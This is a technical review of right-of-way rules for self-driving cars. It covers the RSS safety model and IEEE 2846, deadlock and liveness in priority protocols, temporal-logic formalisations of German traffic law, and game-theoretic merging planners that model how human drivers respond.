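| Distance at which the driver pulls out | What the self-driving car can do | Who is responsible if they crash |
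|---|---|---|
| More than 39.75 m | Slow down or stop with ordinary braking | The self-driving car, if it fails to brake |
| 21.6 to 39.75 m | Stop with harder braking | The other driver, and also the self-driving car if it fails to brake |
| Less than 21.6 m | Brake, but perhaps not stop in time | The other driver |

A driver who pulls out 30 metres ahead of the self-driving car breaks the rule, but the car stops, so there is no crash to assign blame for. The driver gains as much as they would by pulling out in front of any other car that always brakes for people who ignore its priority. Police could fine the driver for failing to yield, but RSS adds no penalty. The main deterrent is the risk of misjudging the distance and ending up in the bottom row, or of pulling out in front of a car that has failed to see the driver.

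*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), an Intel account of RSS, describes a car with the right of way meeting another that is clearly not going to stop. The safe move for the car with the right of way is to yield. A driver could therefore make the other car yield before even entering the junction, by approaching fast enough to look committed. Schelling described this tactic in 1956.

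Giving way once can also make it easier for other drivers to make the car give way again, because the safe distance shrinks as it slows. At 5 m/s, the same response time and braking give a safe distance of only 7.25 metres. After one driver has made the car slow down, later drivers can pull out much closer to it and still be within the rules.

### Why RSS allows a standstill

RSS does not guarantee that a car will make progress. Its proper responses limit how much a car may accelerate, brake or move sideways, but none requires it to move. Two cars that stand still forever at an unsafe distance count as a success in the proof that nobody collides, because they never hit each other.

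Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left out any duty to move for a practical reason. A car works out its proper response to each nearby road user separately and then obeys the strictest limit. They point out that this would fail if a car also had to speed up when somebody approached fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the driver in front.

At an all-way stop, two cars waiting at their lines are a safe distance apart because both can stop short. If one sets off while the other waits, it becomes the car in front and the other must stay back, so RSS in effect gives the turn to whichever car moves first. If both set off together, neither has priority and both must brake, and nothing in the definitions prevents this from happening again. The planner or an additional priority rule must break the tie, and proving liveness, the property that every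 vehicle eventually makes progress, requires more than RSS provides.

### Whether safety costs traffic flow

Mobileye argues that cars can follow RSS without slowing down traffic. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) compare RSS with measures such as speed bumps. Cutting speeds from 50 to 30 km/h makes journeys take 66% longer, whereas an RSS system would step in only when a driver was careless. They propose putting such a system in human-driven cars, where it would brake gently as soon as the distance to the car ahead became unsafe.

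Existing emergency braking systems react only when a crash is perhaps one or two seconds away at the cars' current speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a study in which cars with such systems and a collision warning had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. But if one car is travelling at 10 m/s and the car in front at 9.99 m/s, the system won't react even if they are 3 centimetres apart. The RSS formula requires a gap of 15.4 metres between them, using the values from the top row of the junction example and *B* at 10 m/s².

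They estimate that the proposed system would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, and a similar share of all car accidents if every vehicle follows RSS, has sensors on all sides and fails in no more than one in 100 dangerous situations. The second estimate largely follows from the assumed failure rate.

The paper gives no measurements of traffic flow, but the formula allows a rough check of Mobileye's claim. Suppose 5-metre cars follow one another at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* at 2 m/s² and *B* at 10 m/s². If *b* is 4 m/s², each car needs 90 metres ahead of it, and a lane can carry about 1,130 cars an hour. If *b* is 6 m/s², the distance falls to 50 metres and the lane can carry about 1,950. If drivers followed the two-second rule, it would carry about 1,660. The claim is therefore plausible for cars that react quickly and can reliably brake hard, but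 not for every reasonable choice of values.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off in their original paper. If *B* were infinite, every car would have to treat the one ahead as if it were standing still, and normal traffic would be impossible. Weast makes the same point using the example of a race car. A self-driving car that had to allow for the best brakes on any vehicle in the world would leave very long gaps, hold up traffic and annoy other drivers. Weast proposes tuning the values to what each society expects, so the same software could drive more assertively in one country than in another.

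### Fitting the values to real driving

Researchers have also tried to estimate the values from recorded driving. *SafeCast* (2025) describes a system that predicts how nearby vehicles will move and uses RSS to make those predictions more realistic. The system estimates maximum acceleration, braking limits and sideways movement from each vehicle's recent path, partly to avoid excessive caution. It uses a fixed response time of 0.8 seconds for highways. In the junction example, that response time and braking of 4 m/s² would give a safe distance of 47.1 metres.

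*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses RSS as one of four reference models of how a driver responds to danger. In the paper's version of RSS, the car brakes as soon as both the forward and sideways margins are too small. In another of the four models, based on UN Regulation 157 for automated lane-keeping, the car brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds. With those values, the safe distance in the junction example would fall to 25.9 metres, so a driver who pulled out 35 metres ahead would be in the right. The same driver would be at fault if the calculation used SafeCast's response time.

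Values fitted to local driving could make a self-driving car easier for people to predict, but they also carry over local habits. If drivers routinely force their way in and others brake hard for them, a model fitted to that behaviour will treat hard braking as normal. The resulting higher value of *b* shortens the safe distance, so more of the drivers who force their way in are within the rules.

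### Too cautious or too permissive

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found problems with both optimistic and cautious assumptions about braking. Their research had funding from Intel, where Weast worked. Braking depends on the tyres, the brakes, the slope and the road surface, and a car cannot know all of these exactly. If *b* fell to 1 m/s² on ice, the safe distance in the junction example would rise from 39.75 metres to about 136. A car that always assumed such conditions would be safe, but few people would want to use it.

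Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, each with its own limits. A car on a dry, flat road could then use a much shorter distance than one on an icy hill, and would switch categories when conditions changed. The proof would apply within each category, but there would still be some probability that the car had chosen the wrong one.

They also found that the formula can be too permissive. It compares where the cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision that happens while both are still braking. Suppose two cars are both travelling at 20 m/s and the front car brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car keeps its speed for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². Because the rear car stops in a shorter distance, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the front car slows first, and the rear car gains 1 metre on it before their speeds match, so the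 cars collide if they start less than 1 metre apart.

Mobileye's proof avoids this case by assuming that *b* is smaller than *B*, so that the front car always brakes harder. Koopman and colleagues added a distance requirement for rear cars with better brakes. This correction matters particularly for self-driving cars, because a high value of *b* lets them use short gaps.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, argues for less conservative rules because RSS can sacrifice progress, comfort and fuel efficiency for safety. It suggests letting cars swerve as well as brake, since a car with more ways to escape needs less distance. It also suggests considering turn signals, because other drivers' responsibilities change once a car signals that it wants to move over. A car could then claim a gap partly by signalling, and drivers who refused to make room would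 bear more of the responsibility.

A self-driving car that follows RSS may still be more cautious than the human drivers around it. Weast observes that drivers often cut into traffic in ways that are "provably unsafe" and mostly get away with it. The RSS car has to pass up some of those gaps, and human drivers can keep taking them instead.

Other critics worried that RSS was a way for manufacturers to escape liability, since a car that only had to avoid blame could keep going whenever the other driver was in the wrong. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, replied that RSS never allows a car to cause a collision just because it has the right of way. Under RSS, a car with a green light is at fault if it hits a vehicle blocking the junction. This answers the concern about blocked junctions, but RSS did not address a car that enters too close until the fifth rule.

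Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, also challenged critics to find an accident in which RSS assigned blame against common sense. The company had checked 37 types of crash, covering 99.4% of some 6 million crashes in a US government study, and found that all 37 fitted the model. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* explains how RSS applies to each type. But a set of crashes can test only how RSS assigns blame for crashes, because it leaves out encounters in which one driver pushed in and the other braked in time to avoid a crash.

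### IEEE 2846 and who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values in RSS, since these determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. The engineering standards body IEEE took up part of that task in standard 2846, published in April 2022, which lists the assumptions developers must consider about how other road users might behave. IEEE (2022) limits these to "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which it defines as technically possible and happening at a credible or measurable rate.

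One of the standard's scenarios is an intersection where the self-driving car can see the other road users. Developers must consider that others "may violate or give up the right of way", so a planner that trusted everyone to obey the signals would not meet the requirement. They must also set bounds on how hard another vehicle might brake, how quickly it might change direction and how long its driver might take to respond. But the standard does not prescribe how the car should treat someone who disobeys the signals, and developers can use models other than RSS.

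IEEE 2846 also leaves the choice of numbers largely open. In early 2022, IEEE knew of only two such numbers in regulation. The UN rules for automated lane-keeping treated braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and German rules let a car assume that vehicles ahead would brake at no more than 10 m/s². IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) gives developers methods for choosing and checking values for a particular situation. IEEE has also approved an amendment to the original standard.

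According to Mobileye, an industry alliance in China has gone further and based a standard directly on RSS, including its minimum safe distance and proper response. IEEE 2846 has no pass-or-fail criteria for a given scenario, and IEEE states that the standard does not guarantee a system's overall safety. Two developers can therefore follow IEEE 2846 but choose different response times and braking limits, so one company's car may pull into a gap that the other's would let pass.

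## Priority rules that also prove traffic keeps moving

Four cars reach a crossroads at the same moment, one from each direction. There are no signs or lights, and the law tells each driver to yield to the car on the right. The car from the north has to wait for the car from the west, which has to wait for the car from the south. That car has to wait for the one from the east, which has to wait for the one from the north. All four cars will wait indefinitely if their drivers obey the law.

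Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, trace the problem to the rule comparing two cars at a time. It sets a clear priority between each pair of neighbouring roads, but the four priorities form a circle, so they don't establish an overall order.

In computer science terms, the rule provides safety, meaning that something bad never happens, but not liveness, meaning that something good eventually happens. Mobileye's RSS model also lacks liveness. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026) makes the same distinction for robots. Limits on how close two robots may get rule out collisions, but deadlock comes from a sequence of reactions, so preventing it requires a separate guarantee.

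*Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019) applies four classic conditions for deadlock to cars at a junction:

- Only one car can use the space at a time.
- Cars keep what they already hold while they wait for more.
- Nobody can take it away from them.
- The cars wait for one another in a circle.

A deadlock needs all four conditions, so a designer only has to remove one. The condition that cars use the space one at a time has to stay, because it prevents crashes.

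Human drivers usually break this kind of deadlock by edging forward to see whether the others will let them go. Li and colleagues copied this in simulated traffic. When the front car on every road has stopped and none plans to move, each of those cars makes the smallest available forward move with some probability. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) also adds randomness, with a probability of 0.25, because fixed rules alone can't rule out deadlock.

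If each of the four cars independently moves with that probability, exactly one moves 42% of the time, none moves 32% of the time, and two or more move 26% of the time. A car that moves alone is ahead of the others, so they have a reason to let it go. The chance that nobody has moved after five rounds is about 0.3%. Randomness therefore almost always ends the wait, but it can't guarantee an end by any particular time.

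### Turns, ranked rules and tokens

*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) presents a protocol that avoids both crashes and deadlock if every car follows it. The paper models roads as grids of points and divides time into steps. Every car gets one turn in each step, and cars further along the road take theirs before those behind them. Cars level with each other rank equally. This order can't be circular, because no car can be ahead of itself.

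Before its turn, each car evaluates its possible moves against a ranked list of ten rules, in which safety and traffic law come above making progress. Its preferred move is the one that satisfies the most important rules.

Each car must also keep a backup plan of braking as hard as possible in a straight line until it stops. No car may make a move that would leave itself or any other car unable to do this safely. This rule works much like the safe distance in RSS. In the simulations, cars travel at up to three points per step and can change speed by one point per step, so a car at top speed needs three more points to stop.

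Conflicts arise when a car wants to change lanes into space that another car also needs. The car changing lanes sends a request to the other car, which must be level with it or behind it. It can't send the request if the other car couldn't make enough room even by braking as hard as possible.

The two cars then compare tokens. A car gains one token for every step without progress, and its count resets to zero when it makes progress. The car with more tokens wins, and ID numbers break ties. The winner may change lanes if the move is still safe. A car that loses after receiving a request must brake. Cai and colleagues adapted this scheme from the drinking philosophers problem, a 1984 puzzle by Chandy and Misra about how computer processes can share resources.

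The tokens stop a car from losing forever. Suppose a car with five tokens loses to one with seven. The winner moves and drops to zero, while the loser goes up to six. No car can gain more than one token per step, so a car that started waiting later can't exceed the loser's count. Only a limited number of cars can win before the loser does.

Tokens also remove the advantage of appearing unwilling to yield. In the game of chicken, a driver can gain by approaching too fast to stop. Under this protocol, a car earns no tokens for speed and has no tokens just after it makes progress.

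### What the two theorems assume

The safety theorem states that no two cars ever occupy the same point if they all start with a safe braking plan. At each step, a car with a safe braking plan has at least one permitted move, braking. Every permitted move leaves all the cars with safe braking plans, so the same argument applies at the next step.

The liveness theorem states that every car eventually reaches its destination. The proof works backwards from the exits. The cars nearest an exit can leave, which makes room for those behind them, and so on. This argument fails if traffic fills a loop around a city block, because every car is then waiting for the one in front, as in the four-car deadlock.

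Cai and colleagues rule this out by assuming sparse traffic. If the smallest loop has *M* points, not counting junctions, the number of cars *N* must be less than *M* − 1. With a smallest loop of 40 points, there can be at most 38 cars. That limit applies to the whole road network, so adding more blocks would not raise it. They call the condition conservative because it allows for the worst possible arrangement of cars and destinations.

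The protocol has other demanding assumptions. Every car must follow it, have the same driving abilities, and be able to learn its neighbours' intentions and token counts without communication errors. Roads can have no more than two lanes in each direction. Traffic lights control every junction, so the four-car deadlock never comes up and cars use tokens only to settle lane changes. Each red light must last long enough for waiting cars to change lanes.

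The researchers ran 100 simulations on each of three maps and found no collisions or deadlocks, even with more cars than the theorem allows. By the end of the 250 time steps, an average of 77% of cars had reached their destinations on a straight road, 36% on a grid of small blocks and 43% on a grid of large blocks. New cars kept appearing during the runs, so some had little time to finish. But the theorem sets no limit on how long a journey can take, so a car that arrives after an hour's wait still satisfies it.

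A central computer can keep traffic moving at a junction without traffic lights. In the system described in *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (Lu, 2018), the front car in each lane sends its planned path and timing to the junction's computer, which changes any conflicting plans and sends them back. Lu proves that this prevents both deadlock and starvation, in which one car waits forever while others keep moving. A car at a busy junction can starve if it yields to one intruder after another.

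Such guarantees are easier to apply where one operator controls every vehicle. *OpenRing* (2026) proves that automated guided vehicles cannot deadlock on floors with one-way lanes. Once disturbances end, every crossing to which the coordinator has already committed finishes within a fixed time.

### Writing right-of-way law as formulas

A self-driving car has to follow traffic law that legislators wrote for people. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff translated German intersection rules into temporal logic, which software can check. They drew on the traffic regulations, court decisions, legal commentaries and feedback from lawyers. Temporal logic adds statements about time to ordinary logic, and the version they used can also express durations.

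Their stop-sign rule, with the names of its conditions put into plain English, is:

G((passing the stop line ∧ at a stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light in operation) ⇒ O(G[0, 3 s](stop line ahead ∧ standing still)))

G means "at every moment from now on", or "at every moment in the next 3 seconds" when it is written with that interval. O means "at some earlier moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". The researchers count a car as standing still if its speed is no more than 0.1 m/s, and the stop line as ahead if it is less than 1 metre away.

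If no traffic light is in operation at a stop sign, a car may pass the line only after standing still for 3 seconds at a point less than 1 metre before the line.

Maierhofer and colleagues give each approach a priority number based on its signs. A car going straight on a priority road gets 5, one on a road without signs gets 3, one at a yield sign gets 2, and one at a stop sign gets 1. The car with the higher number goes first. If the numbers are equal, a car coming from the left may enter only if it does not endanger the car on its right.

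The formalized German rule defines "endanger" exactly. The entering car must not make the other car brake at 1 m/s² or harder while they are within 15 metres of each other. It must also stay out of the shared area if the other car will arrive there within 1 second, and for half a second after the other car has left. The rule covers some behaviour that RSS leaves without consequences. A driver who pushes in and forces a car with priority to brake can break the rule even if nobody crashes, so a self-driving car's recordings could show how often people do this.

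In the four-car deadlock, all four roads have the same number. Each car satisfies the formula by staying out of the junction, so all four can wait forever without violating it. One car could also set off without violating the formula if the car on its right stayed put, but the formula doesn't specify which car should go first. Maierhofer and colleagues acknowledge that in some countries, it may be impossible to determine who has the right of way when all the cars arrive together.

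They tested the rules on recorded traffic from two German junctions with priority signs. Almost all drivers respected priority and gave way to oncoming traffic when turning left. About 90% complied with the stop-sign rule, but that figure includes vehicles that never passed a stop sign. Those were the majority, which implies that more than a fifth of the drivers who did pass one broke the rule. Those drivers typically rolled through slowly, or stopped on the line or just beyond it.

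A self-driving car that follows the formula exactly will therefore stop for longer than many of the people around it. Both recorded junctions had signs, so the recordings also can't show how well people follow the yield-to-the-right rule at junctions without signs. The researchers checked that rule only in scenarios they created themselves.

### When somebody ignores the protocol

Cai and colleagues' safety theorem no longer applies if even one driver ignores the protocol, because the proof requires every car to have a safe braking plan at every step. A self-driving car can still keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead, but it may lose its safe braking plan if a person cuts in too closely without sending a request.

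The liveness theorem also fails. A human driver has no token count, so the protocol can't settle who goes first. A dishonest car could claim a thousand tokens and win every contest, and honest cars would have to brake for it. One dishonest car would only delay them, but a steady stream of dishonest cars could keep an honest car waiting forever. Token protocols are hard to exploit only if something verifies the counts.

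*Unsignalized Intersection Management Strategy for Mixed Autonomy Traffic Streams* (2022) describes a junction controller that normally serves vehicles in order of arrival. If a vehicle receives the right of way and keeps it for too long, the controller removes it from the queue and gives the lowest priority to the vehicles in its lane. Traffic from other lanes can then continue, but drivers stuck behind that vehicle have to wait longer.

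Self-driving cars can also deadlock when they all run the same software and none of them misbehaves. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for such cases in a driving simulator. The program draws an arrow from each stopped car to the car it appears to be waiting for, and reports a deadlock if the arrows form a loop. It then adjusts routes and starting times so that cars reach the same space at the same time. In one case, a car going straight and a car turning left each stopped for the other.

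Cheng and colleagues tested Roach, a system trained by trial and error, and OpenCDA, whose cars communicate with each other by radio. In two-hour searches at each of four locations, the program reported an average total of 65.4 deadlocks for Roach and 122.8 for OpenCDA. When the researchers reviewed the recordings by hand, they confirmed only 46.4 and 48.2 of these, so the two systems performed about equally badly, although the paper concludes that Roach cooperates better. OpenCDA's deadlocks show that a radio link is not enough to prevent them. The search deliberately looked for deadlocks, so these counts do not measure how often either system would deadlock in ordinary traffic.

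### When both vehicles expect the other to go

Two cars that try to avoid a standoff by predicting each other's actions can fail if both make the same prediction. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, simulated pairs of small single-passenger vehicles travelling together along an indoor corridor with cones in the way. Each vehicle had its own planner and had no information about the other except its position and motion. The planner scored every combination of paths the two vehicles might take, then used a decision rule to pick one.

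Morales and Ferreri compared two rules on the same cone layouts, with 24 runs for each rule. Under the predictive rule, each vehicle predicted that its partner would take a contested gap and held back, so both stalled. The other rule gave equal weight to both vehicles' interests. The predictive rule caused 0.21 more stalls per run. All of the clear harm came in the clockwise direction, where stalls rose from none to five in 12 runs (0.42 per run) and progress fell from 0.87 to 0.81.

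The sample is small, and the overall increase in stalls is less than twice its standard error of 0.12. But the result matches the "both yield" outcome in the game of chicken, and people have described similar standoffs with robotaxis. The predictive rule also seemed to reduce contact with the cones, but Morales and Ferreri do not count this as a safety benefit because a stopped vehicle can't hit a cone.

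Having each vehicle assume that its partner would make the least helpful move did not help either. The pair made less progress, and stalls in the anticlockwise direction rose from 0.08 to 0.42 per run.

Under the rule that weighed both vehicles' interests, the vehicles provably pick the same combination of paths, so they agree on who goes first without exchanging plans. Each can apply it independently, like a right-of-way rule. This guarantee holds only if both vehicles use the same rule and score the paths the same way, and human drivers can't be relied on to do either.

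### Backing out of a deadlock

Aoki and Rajkumar (2022) argue in *A-DRIVE* that connected cars will sometimes deadlock even with a sound protocol. Small errors in position or timing can make each car at a junction believe that another arrived first. A car can also stop slightly past its line and block oncoming traffic, or two cars can meet on a single-track road too long for them to have detected each other before entering. A-DRIVE is a procedure for getting out of these situations, and it has three priority rules:

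- A car inside the shared stretch of road goes before a car outside it.
- If both are inside, the car that would find it harder to back out goes first.
- If both are outside, random numbers decide.

Connected cars calculate how hard it would be to back out, based on the distance to the nearest passing place and the number of cars behind them, and exchange these values by radio. In the four-car deadlock, they would instead exchange random numbers to settle the order in which they go, so no car would have to edge forward.

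A-DRIVE also has a version for traffic that includes human drivers and other vehicles without radios. Each automated car waits before reversing, for a time that depends on how hard it would be to reverse, plus a small random amount. Suppose that a car waits 1 second for every 10 metres it would have to reverse, and 5 seconds more if there is a car behind it. A car 20 metres from a passing place with nobody behind it would reverse after 2 seconds. A car 60 metres away with another behind it would wait 11 seconds, by which time the first should have started to make room.

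Aoki and Rajkumar compared A-DRIVE with a fixed rule that always made cars from one direction back up. They simulated a single-track section 10 to 100 metres long, with 200 to 800 vehicles an hour in each direction. The two performed similarly in light traffic. In heavier traffic, A-DRIVE had shorter average and worst-case delays, because under the fixed rule, cars from the lower-priority direction sometimes had to reverse several times. The simulations do not prove liveness, and Aoki and Rajkumar assumed that the passing places always had enough room.

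The version of A-DRIVE without radios is also easy to exploit. An automated car reverses to get traffic moving again once its waiting time runs out, so a human driver who knows this can stay put and go first.

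## Merging planners that act to make the other driver yield

A priority protocol doesn't work when a human driver ignores it. Interaction-aware planners instead model how other road users will react to the car's own moves, so they can search for a move that will lead the other driver to yield. This matters most when merging into dense traffic, where there may be no gap unless another driver yields.

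### The freezing robot problem

Many planners first predict where everyone else will go and then look for a path that avoids all of them. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how this causes the freezing robot problem in crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner finds every path forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Part of the cause is uncertainty. If the software assumes only that each person keeps walking at about the same velocity, the area where that person might be grows with every second predicted, and these areas soon cover the whole floor. Several research groups tried to shrink them by better modeling how individuals move. But Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even with perfect predictions, each extra person would take up floor space, and a dense enough crowd would leave no free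 route. People walking shoulder to shoulder can block the way even in a sparse crowd. During one run in a university cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

Drivers make room for one another, as pedestrians do, so a planner should not treat their paths as fixed whatever the robot does. Suppose a car on a slip road needs a 15-metre gap and the cars on the main road are 10 metres apart. A planner that treats their paths as fixed will find nowhere to merge while traffic stays that dense, even though some of those drivers would slow down if the car began to move over.

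Trautman's planner treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts all the paths together, with everyone making some room. If a person doesn't make room, observations of that person come to outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around them. Trautman rejected the alternative of assuming that everyone will give way to whatever path the robot takes, because this would imply that the robot could fully control the crowd and would likely make it obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

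Trautman compared several planners over 488 runs in the cafeteria. One that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the most developed cooperative planner. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, that cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control.

### Planning around the other driver's best response

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues made nearly the same assumption that Trautman had rejected, but for a car dealing with a single driver. Their planner treats the encounter as a leader-follower game in which the car leads and the human responds.

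In a full game, each side would try to influence the other without knowing exactly what the other wanted. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis that sets out the method in detail, gives two reasons for simplifying this. The full game takes far too much computation, and people don't work out equilibria in everyday driving. The planner instead solves one optimisation inside another:

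*g*(*x*, *u*ₐ) = the *u*ₕ that maximises *R*ₕ(*x*, *u*ₐ, *u*ₕ)

chosen plan = the *u*ₐ that maximises *R*ₐ(*x*, *u*ₐ, *g*(*x*, *u*ₐ))

- *x* is the current position, heading and speed of both vehicles.
- *u*ₐ is the self-driving car's steering and acceleration over a short period, and *u*ₕ is the human's.
- *R*ₐ and *R*ₕ are the rewards, which score how well things turn out for the car and for the human.
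- *g* is the human's best response to a given plan.

For each candidate plan, the software predicts how the human driver would respond and scores how good the result would be for the car. The car carries out only the first step of the best plan before the software calculates a new one.

The planner needs an estimate of *R*ₕ, which Sadigh and colleagues obtained from driving recorded in a simulator. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. The reward is a weighted sum of driving features. The method assumes that the probability of a series of actions is proportional to exp(*R*ₕ), so a series that scores one unit lower is about 2.7 times less likely. It then finds the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. The planner uses the same weights for every driver it meets.

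To improve a plan, the software calculates how a small change in *u*ₐ would alter the car's reward, both directly and through the human's response:

d*R*ₐ/d*u*ₐ = ∂*R*ₐ/∂*u*ₐ + (∂*R*ₐ/∂*u*ₕ)(∂*g*/∂*u*ₐ)

The last factor is awkward because *g* has no formula of its own and comes out of an optimisation. But at the human's best response, the slope of *R*ₕ with respect to *u*ₕ is zero, and it must stay zero when the car's plan changes slightly. This gives:

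∂*g*/∂*u*ₐ = −[∂²*R*ₕ/∂*u*ₕ²]⁻¹ [∂²*R*ₕ/∂*u*ₕ∂*u*ₐ]

In a made-up example, a human at speed *h* is behind a self-driving car at speed *a*. The human wants to drive at 30 m/s but also to match the speed of the car in front, so *R*ₕ = −(*h* − 30)² − (*h* − *a*)². The second derivative with respect to *h* is −4 and the mixed derivative is 2, so ∂*g*/∂*a* is ½. If the car slows by 2 m/s, the planner predicts that the human will slow by 1 m/s. L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, can use these gradients to find a good plan in close to real time, although it may miss a better but very different one.

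### Ten people in a driving simulator

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner on ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple top-down simulator. In the control runs, the car's reward favoured speed and avoiding collisions. In the other runs, the researchers added a reward for affecting the human driver in a particular way.

| Effect that the added reward favoured | What the car did | What the participants did | Statistical test |
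|---|---|---|---|
| Human slows down | Merged in front | Drove more slowly | F(1, 160) = 228.54 |
| Human moves left or right | Blocked two of three lanes | Moved towards the open lane | F(2, 227) = 55.58 |
| Human goes first at a junction | Backed up slightly | Went first more often | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41 |

All three differences from the control runs were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The participants moved in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted.

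The planner reversed the car because moving back would make it worthwhile for the human to go, not because anyone had programmed reversing as a signal. This is useful at a four-way stop where both drivers are waiting, because the car ends the deadlock by visibly giving up its turn. On a real road, the planner would also have to check for a vehicle behind the car.

The slowing and lane-changing results are less informative about how people respond to a car's plan. A driver has to brake or steer away when another car suddenly enters their lane, whatever they think that car will do next. The experiment shows a car can force people to react, but it doesn't measure how often they would fail to react in time.

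Later planners use the same kind of influence for different purposes. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car brakes in front of a fast driver to make them change lanes at the widest gap in the traffic. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) proposes steering human drivers into arrangements that use the road more efficiently. Each self-driving car models its influence on one human and treats everyone else's actions as fixed, so if that human brakes hard, the planner doesn't account for how the next driver back will react.

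### Looking five seconds ahead

A merge can take several seconds, and a human can't know a car's exact plan that far ahead. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein, Sadigh and colleagues, 2018) therefore splits the problem between two planners.

The long-horizon planner looks 5 seconds ahead in half-second steps. A full description of the two vehicles takes eight numbers, but the simplest version of the planner uses only three: how far the car is ahead of the human, the car's sideways position and the difference in speed. A fuller version adds the human's sideways position. The planner divides these values into a grid of about 74,000 points for the simple version and 227,000 for the fuller one. It then works backwards from the end of the 5 seconds, calculating how good each point is for the car and for the human.

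The car still moves first, but only for one half-second step at a time. The human responds to that step, and both can react again at the next. The model also allows for human error, since the human is more likely to choose better actions but may not choose the best one.

The short-horizon planner then works out the actual steering and acceleration for the next half second, using a realistic model of how the car moves. It maximises:

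Σ *r*ₐ + *V*(final state)

Here *r*ₐ is the car's reward at each tenth of a second, and *V* is the value the long-horizon planner gives to the position where the car will end up. The car can therefore give up a little reward now to reach a position from which it can overtake.

Fisac and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-lane motorway with a simulated human driver, who could accurately predict the car's path for the next half second. The car's reward favoured driving in the left lane, being ahead of the human and travelling slightly faster than them.

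| Where the car started | Short-horizon planner alone | With the long-horizon planner |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead, in the right lane | Merged slowly in front | Merged quickly in front |
| Behind, in the right lane | Overtook but did not merge | Overtook and merged in front |
| Behind, in the same lane | Sped up, then braked and stayed behind | Overtook and merged back in front |

In the last case, the car with the simple version reached 39.94 m/s (144 km/h), almost 5 m/s above its target speed. With the fuller version, the car first drove up close behind the human driver to press them to move over, which Fisac and colleagues call tailgating, and would change lanes only if they didn't. They point out that a car's aggressiveness depends on the reward its designers choose, and here the reward was higher when the car was in front.

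The short-horizon planner still failed to overtake when the researchers extended it to 2 seconds and started its search from several different paths, which also made it too slow to run in real time. This supports their view that the more realistic game matters, not just the longer horizon. But these demonstrations used only one kind of simulated driver and didn't measure collision rates over a large number of merges.

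### When the other driver doesn't follow

With the payoffs in the earlier game of chicken, committing to go is better than committing to yield only if fewer than 1% of drivers fail to yield. Sadigh's planner in effect sets that share at zero whenever yielding is the human's best response. In Yang and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment, people went ahead of the never-yielding car in 10 of 195 encounters, or about 5%.

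If a self-driving car merges at 25 m/s 10 metres ahead of a driver who is looking at a phone and travelling at 30 m/s, they will collide in 2 seconds if neither reacts. The planner recalculates throughout those 2 seconds, but its model of the human stays the same, so each time it can predict that the driver is about to brake. It updates only the vehicles' positions and speeds, whereas Trautman's planner would gradually stop predicting cooperation.

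Fisac and colleagues found a similar problem even though their simulated driver was attentive. In their main tests, they left out the gradient term for the car's influence on the human, (∂*R*ₐ/∂*u*ₕ)(∂*g*/∂*u*ₐ). When they put it back, the car that started behind in the right lane tried to merge before it had finished overtaking, and hit the human's car. The influence term had led the car to plan its merge around room that the human had not yet made. This happened with both versions of the long-horizon planner.

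Fisac and colleagues tested the 2-second planner behind a human who held a steady 24 m/s and didn't respond to the car. The planner kept predicting that the human would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second to get out of the way. When that didn't happen, the car had to brake abruptly and stay behind.

This also limits how well the approach protects a car from exploitation. Schelling's commitments work because they are visible and irreversible, but other drivers cannot see a car's plan, and the software replaces it after every step. A driver who expects the car to abandon a merge can hold their speed until it does. Sadigh acknowledges that the model of the human would not work well in adversarial situations. The car could make its threat credible by refusing to abandon the merge, but that would mean accepting a crash if the other driver did not yield. Other researchers have instead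 proposed punishing drivers who push in.

The human may also believe that the car should respond to them. A driver on the main road usually has priority over a car joining it and can reasonably expect that car to wait. The rewards in Fisac and colleagues' tests cover safety, progress, lane choice and getting ahead, but not right of way. Two self-driving cars with leader-follower planners could have the same conflict. Each would predict the other will brake, so both would go. In Morales and Ferreri's corridor, by contrast, both vehicles stalled.

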